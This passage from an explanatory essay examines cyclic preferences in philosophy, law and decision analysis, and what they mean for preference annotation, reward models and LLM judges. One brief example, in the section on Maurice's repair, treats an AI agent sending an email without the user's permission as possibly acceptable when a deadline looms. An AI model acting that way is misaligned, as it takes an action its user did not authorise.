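With three or more criteria, this rule is always transitive if and only if every function is linear, $\phi_i(\delta) = t_i\delta$, so that doubling a difference always doubles its importance. The numbers $t_i$ are then exchange rates, and the rule is a weighted sum. If even one function is not linear, transitivity fails for some possible options. With two criteria, the functions need only have the same shape after rescaling the units of one of them, $\phi_1(\delta) = \phi_2(t\delta)$.

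In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, the philosopher Peter Baumann (2022) gives the example of Fred, who is choosing lunch. Pizza costs \$2, spaghetti \$4 and saltimbocca (veal with ham) \$6, and the more expensive the dish, the more Fred likes it. An extra \$2 hardly matters to him, but an extra \$4 does.

| Switch | Taste | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza to spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
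| Spaghetti to saltimbocca | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca to pizza | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Every switch is an improvement, so Fred's preferences form a cycle. The taste column is linear, since two gains of 0.3 equal one loss of 0.6, but the money column isn't, because spending \$4 matters very little to Fred in two steps and a great deal in one. Baumann argues that rationality requires transitivity only when a single criterion matters or when all the criteria are linear. He thinks most choices that matter meet neither condition, and that Fred can't be blamed for not doing better if nothing better is possible.

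Money is a poor example here because someone who ignores a \$2 loss every time ends up much more than \$2 short. Criteria without a natural unit, such as kindness, look more promising. A slightly cooler tone in a chatbot's answer may hardly matter, while the gap between a warm answer and a cruel one may outweigh everything else. But if cruelty is just very bad, a very low kindness score captures that, and no cycle follows. A defender of the cycle has to explain why the gap between two answers should matter in a way that the kindness of each answer does not. Baumann shows that people could have such preferences without being confused, but not that they have good reason to.

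### Outranking methods

The field of multi-criteria decision analysis helps organisations make choices such as where to build an airport. Some of its methods work without a common scale. In the 1960s the French mathematician Bernard Roy developed ELECTRE, the first of the outranking methods. In its original version, option X outranks option Y if X passes two tests.

- Concordance: the criteria on which X is at least as good as Y carry enough of the total weight, say 60 percent.
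- Discordance: there is no criterion on which Y leads X by more than a set margin. A larger lead acts as a veto.

The weights work like votes. Each weight sets how much a criterion's support counts, regardless of the size of the lead, so the weights are not exchange rates between criteria. The veto is meant to address the objection to counting.

If we compare the three chatbot responses again, with equal weights and a veto for any lead of more than five points, A still outranks B and B still outranks C. Two criteria favour C over A, but A's six-point lead in accuracy stops C from outranking it. A doesn't outrank C either, because only one criterion favours A. The two are incomparable, which means that neither is better and they aren't equally good. The veto therefore removes the cycle, though it wouldn't have if C had scored 5 for accuracy.

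Raising the concordance threshold also prevents some cycles. Ties aside, a threshold above two thirds rules out cycles of three options, just as it does for annotators' majorities. Ruling out cycles of four requires a threshold above three quarters, and every increase leaves more pairs incomparable.

The original method bases its recommendation on a kernel, a set of options that don't outrank one another but that, between them, outrank every option outside the set. With the veto in place, the kernel is A and C. A outranks B, which rules out B, and C stays in because only B outranks it. This is tolerable as a shortlist for a person to examine, but it would be an odd target for training because it keeps the least accurate response. A cycle of three has no kernel, so analysts merge its members and treat them as tied.

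ELECTRE III, a later version, produces a ranking. One pass repeatedly removes the strongest remaining option and another repeatedly removes the weakest, judging strength by how many options each one outranks and how many outrank it. One option finishes above another only if neither pass puts it lower, so some pairs can remain incomparable. These methods allow cycles in the comparisons but not in the recommendation. However, the analyst has to choose the weights, thresholds and vetoes, and these choices can change the recommendation.

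### Rules that leave some choices open

Cycles can also arise when a rule settles some comparisons and leaves others to personal preference. *The Inevitability and Ubiquity of Cycling in All Feasible Legal Regimes* (Katz and Sandroni, 2016) argues that such rules make cycles unavoidable in law. One of its examples is the defence of duress, which excuses people who commit a crime under a serious enough threat. Suppose a writer would rather help rob a bank than suffer severe burns, and would rather suffer the burns than lose a treasured manuscript.

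- Threatened with burns, the writer helps with the robbery, which duress excuses.
- Choosing between burns and the manuscript, the writer accepts the burns, as anyone is free to do.
- Threatened with the loss of the manuscript, the writer gives it up, because duress does not cover threats to property.

The writer's own ranking is transitive, but the choices are cyclic.

The theorem assumes a finite set of at least three options. For every pair, a legal system makes either one option legal or both. A law-abiding citizen has a strict, transitive ranking and takes their favourite among the legal options. Katz and Sandroni call a legal system option-stratified if every option can be given a number such that, in each pair, only the option with the higher number is legal, or both are legal if the numbers are equal. They prove that an option-stratified system never produces cyclic choices, and that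 any other system produces them for at least one ranking. Duress fails the condition because both options are legal in the first two pairs, so all three options would need the same number. Robbing the bank to save the manuscript would then be legal, but it is not.

Lawmakers could avoid cycles only by adopting an option-stratified system, which would be very crude. Wherever the law leaves people free to choose between options that affect only themselves, it would have to rank those options equally. If one option is worth a million dollars to the chooser and another is worth one dollar, the law would have to let people impose a given risk on a stranger to pursue either one, or forbid it for both. Katz and Sandroni also prove that combining legal doctrines can create cycles even if each doctrine fits a ranking on the pairs it covers. With at least three options and two doctrines, no method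 of combining the doctrines can guarantee an option-stratified system if it follows them whenever all those that apply agree.

The main theorem guarantees only that some ranking leads to a cycle, and a citizen whose preferences match the law will never notice one. The argument still applies to an AI system that serves its users' wishes within rules. Suppose a chatbot may reveal someone's secret to protect a user from injury, but not to save the user money. A user who would rather reveal the secret than risk injury, and would rather risk injury than lose the money, puts the chatbot in the writer's position. The chatbot's three choices would each be correct under the rules, but no scalar reward could reproduce all of them.

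### Judge models and checklists

Judge models often weigh several criteria at once, and some of their cycles may come from combining those criteria. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 prompts, each with its own checklist written by a language model. The small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced several responses to each prompt, and the larger Qwen3-14B compared them in pairs. In one condition, the judge saw the whole checklist and gave one overall verdict on each pair. In the other, it judged each pair separately on each checklist item.

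Zhang and colleagues measured how often the verdicts contained a cycle of any length and how often there was no Condorcet winner. With enough responses per prompt, both problems were frequent in both conditions, though judging item by item reduced them.

The reduction fits the idea that some cycles come from combining criteria, but the two conditions are not fully comparable. The item-by-item figure averages over items, so a prompt where one item in ten produces a cycle counts as one tenth of a cycle, while a cycle in the overall verdicts counts in full. A narrow question may also be easier to answer consistently. The remaining cycles can't come from weighing one item against another. They may be random error, even though the judge's scores were averaged over repeated queries and both orders of presentation. The items themselves may also have several aspects. For example, whether an answer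 is "clear" depends on both its wording and its structure.

Splitting the list also postpones the problem, because training still has to combine the separate verdicts. Preferring whichever response wins on most items can produce a cycle even if the judge is perfectly transitive on each one, as with accuracy, kindness and brevity. A weighted sum of separate scores for each response can't produce a cycle, but someone has to choose the weights. Zhang and colleagues' method concentrates on the item where the model is doing worst. In the main method they compared it with, a language model generates the weights.

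## Cycles that come from values that depend on what is compared

The three chatbot responses formed a cycle although their scores never changed. Temkin traces cycles to values that change depending on which alternative an outcome is compared with, and he thinks many moral ideals work this way. In *Rethinking the Good* (2014), an article based on his book of the same name, he contrasts two views of what makes one outcome better than another.

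- On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features. We can look at the outcome by itself, give it a score, and compare that score with the scores of other outcomes.
- On the Essentially Comparative View, which features matter, and how much, can depend on the alternative. The same outcome can have one value next to B and another next to C.

The Internal Aspects View implies transitivity if the scores are single numbers. On the Essentially Comparative View, we have no reason to expect transitivity, because the considerations that put A above B and B above C may not matter in a choice between A and C.

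### Torture and mosquito bites

Temkin supports the comparative view with spectrum arguments, which link two very different options by a long series of small changes. The philosopher Stuart Rachels devised the first spectrum argument against transitivity in 1993. Temkin's version starts with two questions he has put to thousands of people. Would you rather have a certain pain, or a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long? And would you rather have a very long life with 15 mosquito bites a month plus two years of excruciating torture, or the same life with 16 bites a month and no torture? He estimates that over 95 percent choose the shorter pain, and over 95 percent choose the extra monthly bite.

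These answers produce a cycle:

1. Imagine a series of very long lives, all with 15 mosquito bites a month. Life 1 also contains two years of torture.
2. Life 2 contains a slightly milder pain instead, but it lasts at least twice as long. By the usual answer to the first question, life 1 is better than life 2.
3. Each later life makes the pain slightly milder and much longer again, so each life is better than the next.
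4. In the last life, the pain is no worse than one extra mosquito bite a month, though it goes on for most of the life.
5. By the usual answer to the second question, the last life is better than life 1.

Suppose each step makes the pain a tenth milder and doubles its length. If we multiply intensity by length, total pain goes up by 80 percent at every step, which explains why each life seems worse than the one before. After 50 steps, the pain is about half a percent as intense as the torture and lasts more than two quadrillion years. By multiplication, the last life is by far the worst, but most people refuse to multiply here because they think no number of mosquito bites adds up to torture. Temkin explains this by arguing that adding up pain is appropriate when two pains are similar, but not when one would ruin part of a life and the other would hardly affect it.

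Temkin used to conclude that "better than" is not transitive. He now concludes only that transitivity and the two common answers can't all be right, and that giving up any of them seems unacceptable. Total utilitarians, who rank outcomes by their total wellbeing, give up the second answer and say that enough mosquito bites are worse than torture. Muñoz prefers to explain such cycles by fixed values with several dimensions. Oscar Horta's *In Defense of the Internal Aspects View* argues that our intuitions about these cases are inconsistent and that rejecting transitivity doesn't solve the problem.

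Horta's diagnosis is plausible, because nobody has much idea what two quadrillion years of mild itching would be like. Temkin notes that a similar argument works with many people living at the same time instead of one very long life. With the same steps, however, that version would need more than a quadrillion people, which is no easier to imagine. Rejecting transitivity also leaves open which life to pick, just as the coffee drinker's cycle left open which cup to take.

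Baumann, who defended Fred's cyclic preferences about lunch, avoids spectrum arguments because they depend on controversial assumptions about how much intensity of pain can be traded for how much duration. Critics can also reply that transitivity obviously fails if you change the criteria between comparisons, whereas Fred uses the same two criteria, taste and money, every time. Baumann's account is still comparative, because he thinks no option has a value by itself. In his view, to want something is always to prefer it to something else, so options have no separate scores to rank.

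He accepts one limit on these cycles. Good things are better than neutral things, and neutral things are better than bad ones, so a cycle can't mix options from these groups. Fred's preferences may cycle through three good lunches, but not through a good lunch, a neutral one and food poisoning. For a chatbot, this would allow a cycle among three good answers but not one in which a harmful answer beats a good one.

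### Keeping the menu fixed

In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield accepts for the sake of argument that value depends on the alternatives, but denies that cycles follow. One of his examples is Temkin's treatment of a puzzle about three populations. In A, everyone has a very good life. A+ has the same people plus a second group whose lives are worth living but modestly good. B has the same people as A+, all equally well off. Total well-being is much higher in B than in A+, but each member of the original group is worse off than in A. Temkin thinks that A is better than B, B is better than A+, and, in some versions of the case, A+ is better than A.

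Handfield points out that each verdict applies to a different menu, or set of available options. A beats B when only A and B are available, B beats A+ when only those two are, and so on. We can't infer from these verdicts which option is best when all three are available. If we keep the menu fixed, the ranking may be transitive, and then at least one option is no worse than any other.

If an option's value depends on what it is compared with, we can no longer combine verdicts from different sets of options. Temkin points out that people rely on doing so in everyday choices, much as sorting algorithms do. For example, someone choosing between seven cars can compare two at a time, drop the loser each time, and decide after six comparisons. Handfield thinks Temkin exaggerates the importance of this kind of inference.

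For preference training, though, the loss would be serious. If an annotator's verdict on two responses holds only when there are no other options, it gives no guidance about what the model should write when it has countless options.

### Politeness, cowardice and finer descriptions

Some menu-dependent choices are easier to defend than Temkin's. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a guest whose friend offers a choice of two fruits and keeps the other. In the version retold in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018), the guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one. The guest's choices form a cycle without being foolish.

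Sen also described someone who would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice between tea and cocaine. The offer of cocaine gives the guest information about the host. In the fruit example the guest learns nothing new, but taking the big apple is greedy if the friend would get the small one and harmless if the friend would get an orange.

The philosopher John Broome gives a similar example. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains to sit at home would make him look like a coward.

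The standard repair is to describe the options more finely. Staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is one option, and staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is another. Maurice's preferences then form an ordinary ranking:

$$\text{home (not Rome)} \succ \text{Rome} \succ \text{mountains} \succ \text{home (not mountains)}$$

The same repair works for the fruit example. The guest most prefers taking the big apple when that leaves the friend an orange, then taking the orange, then the small apple, and finally the big apple when that leaves the friend the small apple.

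If any difference between options may count, the repair can remove any cycle, and transitivity rules out nothing. Baumann imagines Kurt, who cares only about taste and prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach, and a peach to a banana. Kurt can distinguish a banana he chose over an apple from a banana he could have swapped for a peach, rank the former first and the latter last, and claim to be consistent.

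Baumann adds that the repair removes what makes transitivity useful. If we label every option with its alternative, "A rather than B" and "B rather than C" have no option in common. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, we then can't infer anything about how they would choose between A and C.

Broome therefore restricts which differences count. Mamou describes two versions of the restriction. In one, two outcomes are distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In the other, people may distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but must be indifferent between them unless the difference justifies a preference. Kurt's preferences are irrational under both versions, since the banana tastes the same either way. Whether Maurice's are too depends on whether avoiding the look of cowardice is a good enough reason to treat the two evenings at home differently.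 Checking for consistency isn't enough to settle that, so someone has to judge which reasons are good.

The philosopher James Dreier thought this restriction too strict. On his view, whether Maurice's preferences are rational depends on what Maurice himself cares about. They are rational if he cares about how staying at home relates to the particular alternative, but not if he doesn't care about that relation or simply hadn't noticed the cycle. Dreier's test is whether Maurice would prefer staying at home, having turned down only Rome, to mountaineering.

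Mamou replies with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for a different reason. She loves skiing and Rome, but in Rome she gets homesick if she knows she could have stayed at home. For her, the value of Rome changes, while staying at home is always worse than mountaineering. She fails Dreier's test, although her preferences seem as sensible as Maurice's. Mamou concludes that we need a theory of which features of a choice are relevant to the person making it, and that standard decision theory doesn't supply one.

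### Judging a model's cycle

Dreier's approach suits people choosing for themselves. A judge model chooses on behalf of users, so the judge's own values are not decisive. It is more useful to ask Broome's question of whether the difference between the two comparisons gives users a reason to want different verdicts.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about mixing two medicines, and the candidate responses are a refusal, a partial answer and a full answer with some risky details. A judge might prefer the refusal to the full answer because the comparison draws attention to the risk. It might prefer the full answer to the partial one because the comparison draws attention to what the partial answer leaves out. And it might prefer the partial answer to the refusal because the refusal seems too cautious by comparison.

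Maurice's repair does not justify the judge's cycle. It would distinguish refusing when a partial answer was possible from refusing when the only alternative was the risky answer, but the chatbot could have written any of the three responses in every case. The user also sees only one response, so the rejected one can't change what the chosen one means to them. The pairs differ only in what the judge noticed, and the cycle is an error in the sense that at least one verdict would have to change if the judge kept all three responses in mind.

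One response can also reveal a fact about another, as the offer of cocaine does about the host. If response B points out that a court case cited in response A doesn't exist, an annotator will rightly mark A down, but an annotator who compared A with C may have missed the problem. The remedy is to use that information in every comparison that involves A.

Maurice's defence is stronger for AI agents that face a short list of possible actions. Sending an email without permission may be acceptable if the only alternative is to miss a deadline, but unacceptable if the agent could have asked the user first. Scalar rewards can represent this difference because a reward depends on the prompt as well as the response. If the prompt lists the available actions, the same email can have a high reward in one situation and a low one in another. Listing the actions is a form of the fine-description repair,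 and it is legitimate here because the available actions differ between the situations.

### Written reasoning and shifting standards

Language models may also change their standard from one comparison to the next. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) links cycles in models' judgments of search results to the several valid ways a document can be relevant to a difficult query. If one article explains the theory behind a question and another works through a similar case, the choice of the more relevant one may depend on what a third article contains.

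An earlier experiment suggests that asking for written reasoning makes such shifts more common. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) had ten models compare items in pairs, either giving a verdict directly or writing out their reasoning first. The researchers then sampled sets of five items and counted how many contained no cycle. When Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, compared summaries for coherence, the share of sets without a cycle fell from 91.0 percent with direct verdicts to 65.0 percent with written reasoning. Its agreement with human judgments barely changed, from 67.8 to 67.2 percent.

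The other nine models also became less transitive on summaries. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra text may lead a model to apply different standards to different comparisons. Another of their results counts against this as a full explanation. All ten models also became less transitive when judging which of two events came first, a task with a single standard. Llama-3-8B's transitivity on that task fell from 88.2 to 62.2 percent.

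Random error could produce falls of this size. Suppose a judge has a perfect ranking but reverses each verdict with some fixed probability. Reversing 1.6 percent of verdicts would leave about 91 percent of sets free of cycles, and reversing 7 percent would leave about 65 percent. Longer outputs give a model more opportunities to make mistakes, so error could explain the result without any change of standard. If the standard does change, it may vary between runs as well as between pairs, and only a change that depends on the pair would resemble Maurice's.

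Another possible cause is position bias, a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first or second. A judge that always picks the first answer will produce a cycle if it sees A before B, B before C and C before A. But position bias doesn't seem to explain the effect of written reasoning. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that prompting judges to reason step by step reduced their position bias but made their preferences less transitive.

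They also found that, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, verdicts were non-transitive on about 4 percent of prompts when the three models being judged clearly differed in quality, and on 8.5 percent when all three were similar. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo gave non-transitive verdicts on more than 20 percent of prompts in both cases.

All these judges date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers used prompts to ask them to reason. Newer models learn to reason during training, and the evidence on them is mixed. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared the small model Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode on and off. When the researchers padded the worse answers, the model's consistency was 83.5 percent with thinking and 73.9 percent without. This score measures resistance to bias, and a judge that resists bias could still produce cycles.

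*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports less encouraging results for four small models prompted to explain their reasoning before choosing. Estimated position bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B and reversed direction for Qwen 3 8B, from 0.31 to −1.14.

Models trained to reason still produce cycles. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models, including the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. In one task the models had to decide which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete. Violations of transitivity remained when the researchers kept the wording and order of the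 options fixed.

A Temkin-style defence is possible for cycles in moral dilemmas, since different considerations might matter for different pairs of people. But every model Chawla and colleagues tested also had violations on factual questions, such as which of two American cities has more people, where no change of standard could justify a cycle. Their explanation is that a model holds several rankings and uses one or another each time it answers. If so, its cycles are more like those of the 100 annotators than Maurice's, because the ranking it uses varies from answer to answer regardless of which pair is compared.

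More capable models seem to have fewer cycles on the whole. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. The more capable the model, the less likely three randomly picked options were to form a cycle, with a correlation of −0.67 when the tasks were questions to answer. The pattern has exceptions. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7 percent of cases, while the newer Llama-4 and Gemini-2.5 did so in 12.2 and 15.3 percent.

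None of these studies compares how often a reasoning model produces cycles with its thinking on and off, so it is unclear whether the fall that Liu and colleagues found would occur in current models. Their suggestion about shifting standards is easier to check, because models usually state their criteria when they reason in writing. Researchers can see, for example, whether a judge praises a summary for the order of its sentences in one pair and for the links between them in another. However, the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its verdict. Even if the criterion did change, the cycle would be legitimate only if readers had some reason to care about order in one pair and links in the other.

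## Cycles that come from forcing a choice between options that cannot be ranked

A cycle can also come from the way someone asks the question. If a form has no tie option, annotators must pick a response even when they think neither is better. Several such picks can form a cycle even if the annotators' real preferences contain none.

### The small-improvement argument

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between two successful careers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, so it is tempting to conclude that they are equally good. A small improvement tests that conclusion. Call the legal career A, the same career with slightly better pay A+, and the musical career B. The argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives in general form, then runs as follows:

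1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, so A+ would be better than B.
5. Therefore A and B are not equally good.

Two envelopes that each hold \$100 are equally good, so adding a dollar to one makes it the better choice, but adding a dollar to a lawyer's salary doesn't make law a better career than music.

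Raz calls such options incommensurable, and they are also incomparable in ELECTRE's sense. Two options can have different merits and still be comparable. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the example of preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each offers something the other lacks, but nobody finds them hard to rank.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people's preferences have gaps. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites two experiments by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference can't explain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that incomplete preferences occur.

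### Parity, vagueness and ignorance

The philosopher Ruth Chang agrees that neither career is better and that they aren't equally good, but she thinks we can still compare them. She says they are "on a par", which she regards as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. One of her examples is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. A line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, could run from Michelangelo to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. We can compare that last sculptor with Mozart, and Chang thinks a small difference in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable, so we can work back up the line and compare Michelangelo with Mozart too. The argument looks uncomfortably like the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, so a single grain must be a heap.

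Broome, who wanted to restrict how finely we describe Maurice's options, thinks the hard cases are just vague. In a collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz, he compares "better" with "redder". Pure red is definitely redder than a reddish orange, bluish purple definitely isn't, and some colours in between are borderline. In the same way, a brilliant musical career may be definitely better than a given legal career and a dismal one definitely worse, with borderline cases in between. A small pay rise can leave the comparison borderline, so the small-improvement argument doesn't require a new relation.

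Chang replies in the same collection that we can settle a vague case by decree. If it is unclear whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can decide to count him as bald, and there is nothing left to find out. But if we decree that investment banking is a better career than interior design, the question of which is better remains open.

One career may also be better, or the two may be equal, and we don't know which. Someone who can't tell which of two suitcases is heavier still won't know after adding a coin to one. Wang objects using Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and looking after his mother. The student would still find the choice hard if he knew exactly what each option would achieve, so ignorance of the consequences isn't the only difficulty. But he could still be ignorant of how much they matter. Chang's objection to vagueness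 doesn't rule out ignorance, because a decree about which suitcase is heavier wouldn't settle the question either.

Preference training mostly does not depend on resolving this dispute. On all three accounts, annotators may have no preference to report, and a forced choice then provides little information about the responses. The practical difference is that more time or better information might help an annotator who is merely ignorant.

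### How forced choices form a cycle

Suppose someone must choose between every pair of careers and tosses a coin whenever they can't rank the two. They always take A+ over A, which leaves four equally likely results.

| A or B? | A+ or B? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | Ranking: A+, A, B |
| B | A+ | Ranking: A+, B, A |
| B | B | Ranking: B, A+, A |
| A | B | Cycle: A+ over A, A over B, B over A+ |

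So there is a one in four chance of a cycle, although the person's only real preference is for A+ over A. Their preferences are incomplete but acyclic, and the cycle comes from using a coin to choose between options they cannot rank.

With more options, cycles quickly become almost certain. If each career has two versions, one better paid than the other, the person tosses four coins, and 10 of the 16 possible results contain a cycle. With three versions of each, they toss nine coins, and 492 of the 512 results (96 percent) contain one.

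Cycles can also arise without randomness. In his own chapter of the collection, Herlitz describes someone who enjoys a Chablis slightly more than a Pinot Grigio but can't rank either against a Bordeaux. When enjoyment doesn't decide between two wines, they choose the one produced in the more environmentally friendly way. The Pinot Grigio is the greenest, followed by the Bordeaux and then the Chablis. They therefore choose the Chablis over the Pinot Grigio, the Pinot Grigio over the Bordeaux, and the Bordeaux over the Chablis.

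An instruction to choose the shorter response when neither is better could have the same effect on annotators. Suppose A+ is response A with a useful example added, and B is longer than A but shorter than A+. If annotators can't rank B against either version, they will choose A+ over A because it is better, A over B because it is shorter, and B over A+ because it is shorter. They will all produce the same cycle, so averaging more answers won't remove it.

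The wine drinker could escape the cycle by first dropping any wine that is less enjoyable than another on the menu. That removes the Pinot Grigio, and the tie-breaker then selects the Bordeaux. But if the restaurant runs out of Chablis, the same rule selects the Pinot Grigio, so removing a wine the drinker wasn't going to order changes which one they order.

### What training does with forced choices

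If annotators compare each pair only once, a reward model fits their random choices between options they cannot rank. When those choices create a cycle, the fitted rewards are all equal, so the model loses even the real preference for A+ over A. Otherwise, the choices produce a ranking in which B's position is due to chance.

More data removes chance, but the model still has to rank the options. Suppose annotators choose A+ over A 90 percent of the time and split evenly on the other two pairs. The best-fitting rewards are about 0.58 for A+, 0 for B and −0.58 for A.

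| Comparison | Annotators' choices | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 90% | 76% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 64% |
| B over A | 50% | 64% |

The model represents two preferences that do not exist and understates the real one. If training favours higher rewards as strongly as in the earlier example ($\beta = 3$), it multiplies the probability of A+ relative to B by about 5.6.

Choosing A+ over B is not a mistake if neither is better. But a reward model trained on that choice learns that what distinguishes A+ from B makes a response better, and it applies this to new responses. Wang points out that the data can't show whether there was a preference to learn. The record is the same whether someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday prefers Lisbon, picked arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and talked themselves into a preference.

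### Why a tie is not incomparability

Letting annotators answer "tie" does not solve the problem if training counts a tie as half a win for each response. Annotators no longer have to choose at random, but the data still contain a 50–50 split, and the model learns the same unfounded ranking.

A model could instead predict a tie whenever two rewards are within some threshold of each other, as in the example of the thousand cups of coffee. This works for A+, A and B if B's reward lies between the other two. It fails once we add B+, a better version of the musical career. Suppose B+ beats B, but no legal career can be ranked against any musical one. If A's reward is no higher than B's, then B+ exceeds A as well as B by more than the threshold, so the model predicts that B+ beats A. If B's reward is lower than A's, the same reasoning makes A+ beat B. Treating incomparable options as ties therefore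 forces the model to rank some pairs that the annotator can't.

People also sometimes state a weak preference even when they could give a neutral answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants could call one response "much better" or "slightly better" than the other, or call the two "about the same". When ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, they favoured the same response in 73.9 percent of the cases first marked "much better", but in only 58.6 percent of those first marked "slightly better". These figures are rough because so few people took part, but they suggest that some slight preferences are little more than guesses.

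Forms could offer "incomparable" as a separate answer. Wang doubts this would work on a large scale, because distinguishing incomparability from indifference and uncertainty takes careful conceptual work. A follow-up question might be easier. If an annotator says that neither response is better, the form could show a slightly improved version of one and ask again. An annotator who now prefers the improved version probably meant a tie. One who still can't choose probably didn't mean a tie, provided they noticed the change and think it makes that response better. This method can't separate incomparability from ignorance or vagueness, but annotators don't need to know any of these terms to use it.

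Judge models could also be allowed to leave a pair unranked, though they may do so too often. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on sets of preferences that ranked some pairs of items and left others open. The models sometimes called a comparison undetermined even though the given preferences settled it.

### Do annotations record preferences at all?

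Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out whether annotators have preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research, including Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Later work suggested that people without an opinion will give one to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

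Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same pattern in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. They found 44 cases in which an annotator had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 of these cases and had constructed one on the spot in 14. One annotator rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

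They also examined PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful prompts are. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, 16.7 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts, because inconsistent annotators tended to give lower ratings.

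This evidence shows that some annotations don't record a stable preference, but not how many. Ghafouri and colleagues chose the 44 cases because the scores disagreed, so 25 out of 44 is the rate of missing preferences among inconsistent cases, not among all annotations. People may also use a 100-point scale loosely and still choose consistently between two responses. The link between inconsistency and low harm ratings could partly come from the scale, since someone who rates everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

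The greeting and the role-model question also call for different treatment. People have little reason to care how a chatbot says hello, so a developer loses little by discarding the ratings of greetings. The neutral answer about Kanye is closer to a case of incomparability, because balance and directness both matter and there may be no fixed way to weigh one against the other. Discarding the ratings of that answer would remove evidence that the two conflict.

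AI models' forced choices also depend on wording. In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026), eight models chose between competing values in dilemmas that were each worded five ways. They gave the same answer to all five versions in 57.4 to 69.2 percent of cases, depending on the model. Random choices between two options would all match about 6 percent of the time, so most of the models' choices were not arbitrary. Models were most consistent when the values were far apart, as with hedonism and universalism, which is further evidence that a difference in kind doesn't by itself make options hard to rank.

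### Hard choices and the design of AI

Chang thinks AI developers make a basic mistake when they assume that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another. *Human in the Loop!* proposes that machines should recognise when options are on a par and ask a person to decide. In her view, people can resolve such a choice by committing to one option, which gives them a new reason to favour it, but a machine can't make that commitment for them. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she compares a machine that settles hard choices with well-meaning parents who pick their child's career. The parents' choices need not be bad, but the child ends up living the life the parents wanted.

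*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project in which her team is testing the idea with simplified models. In recruitment, one application, the system would ask the hiring committee which values matter most when two candidates are on a par, and the answer would also shape its later decisions.

Chang holds that two options being on a par never makes it permissible to choose between them by tossing a coin. This seems too strict. Wang thinks an arbitrary pick is fine when choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, but not for Sartre's student. Wang also notes that a self-driving car can't hand every hard choice back to its driver.

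Chang's criticism applies less directly to chatbots than to systems that act on their own. A chatbot's reward model ranks responses rather than the options they discuss. If a user asks whether to become a lawyer or a musician, the chatbot could score highest by explaining why neither is better and asking what the user wants to commit to. Scalar rewards allow this, but they cause trouble when the responses themselves are incomparable, for example when one is more accurate and another is kinder.

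Wang suggests detecting such cases with several reward models that weigh the criteria slightly differently. The system prefers an option if all the models score it highest, and treats the choice as hard if they disagree. For the three responses about the business plan, models with exchange rates from 0.5 to 4 would agree on B over C but disagree about A and B. If A gained one more point for brevity, it would overtake B at a rate of 1 instead of 2, so the models would still disagree, which fits the small-improvement argument.

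Wang offers this as a concept and hasn't tested it. Someone would have to decide which weights are reasonable, and a wider range would make more choices count as hard. The models would also have to differ only in those weights. If their outputs differed because they had too little training data, the system would treat that lack of data as a hard choice.

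## What acting on a cycle costs an agent

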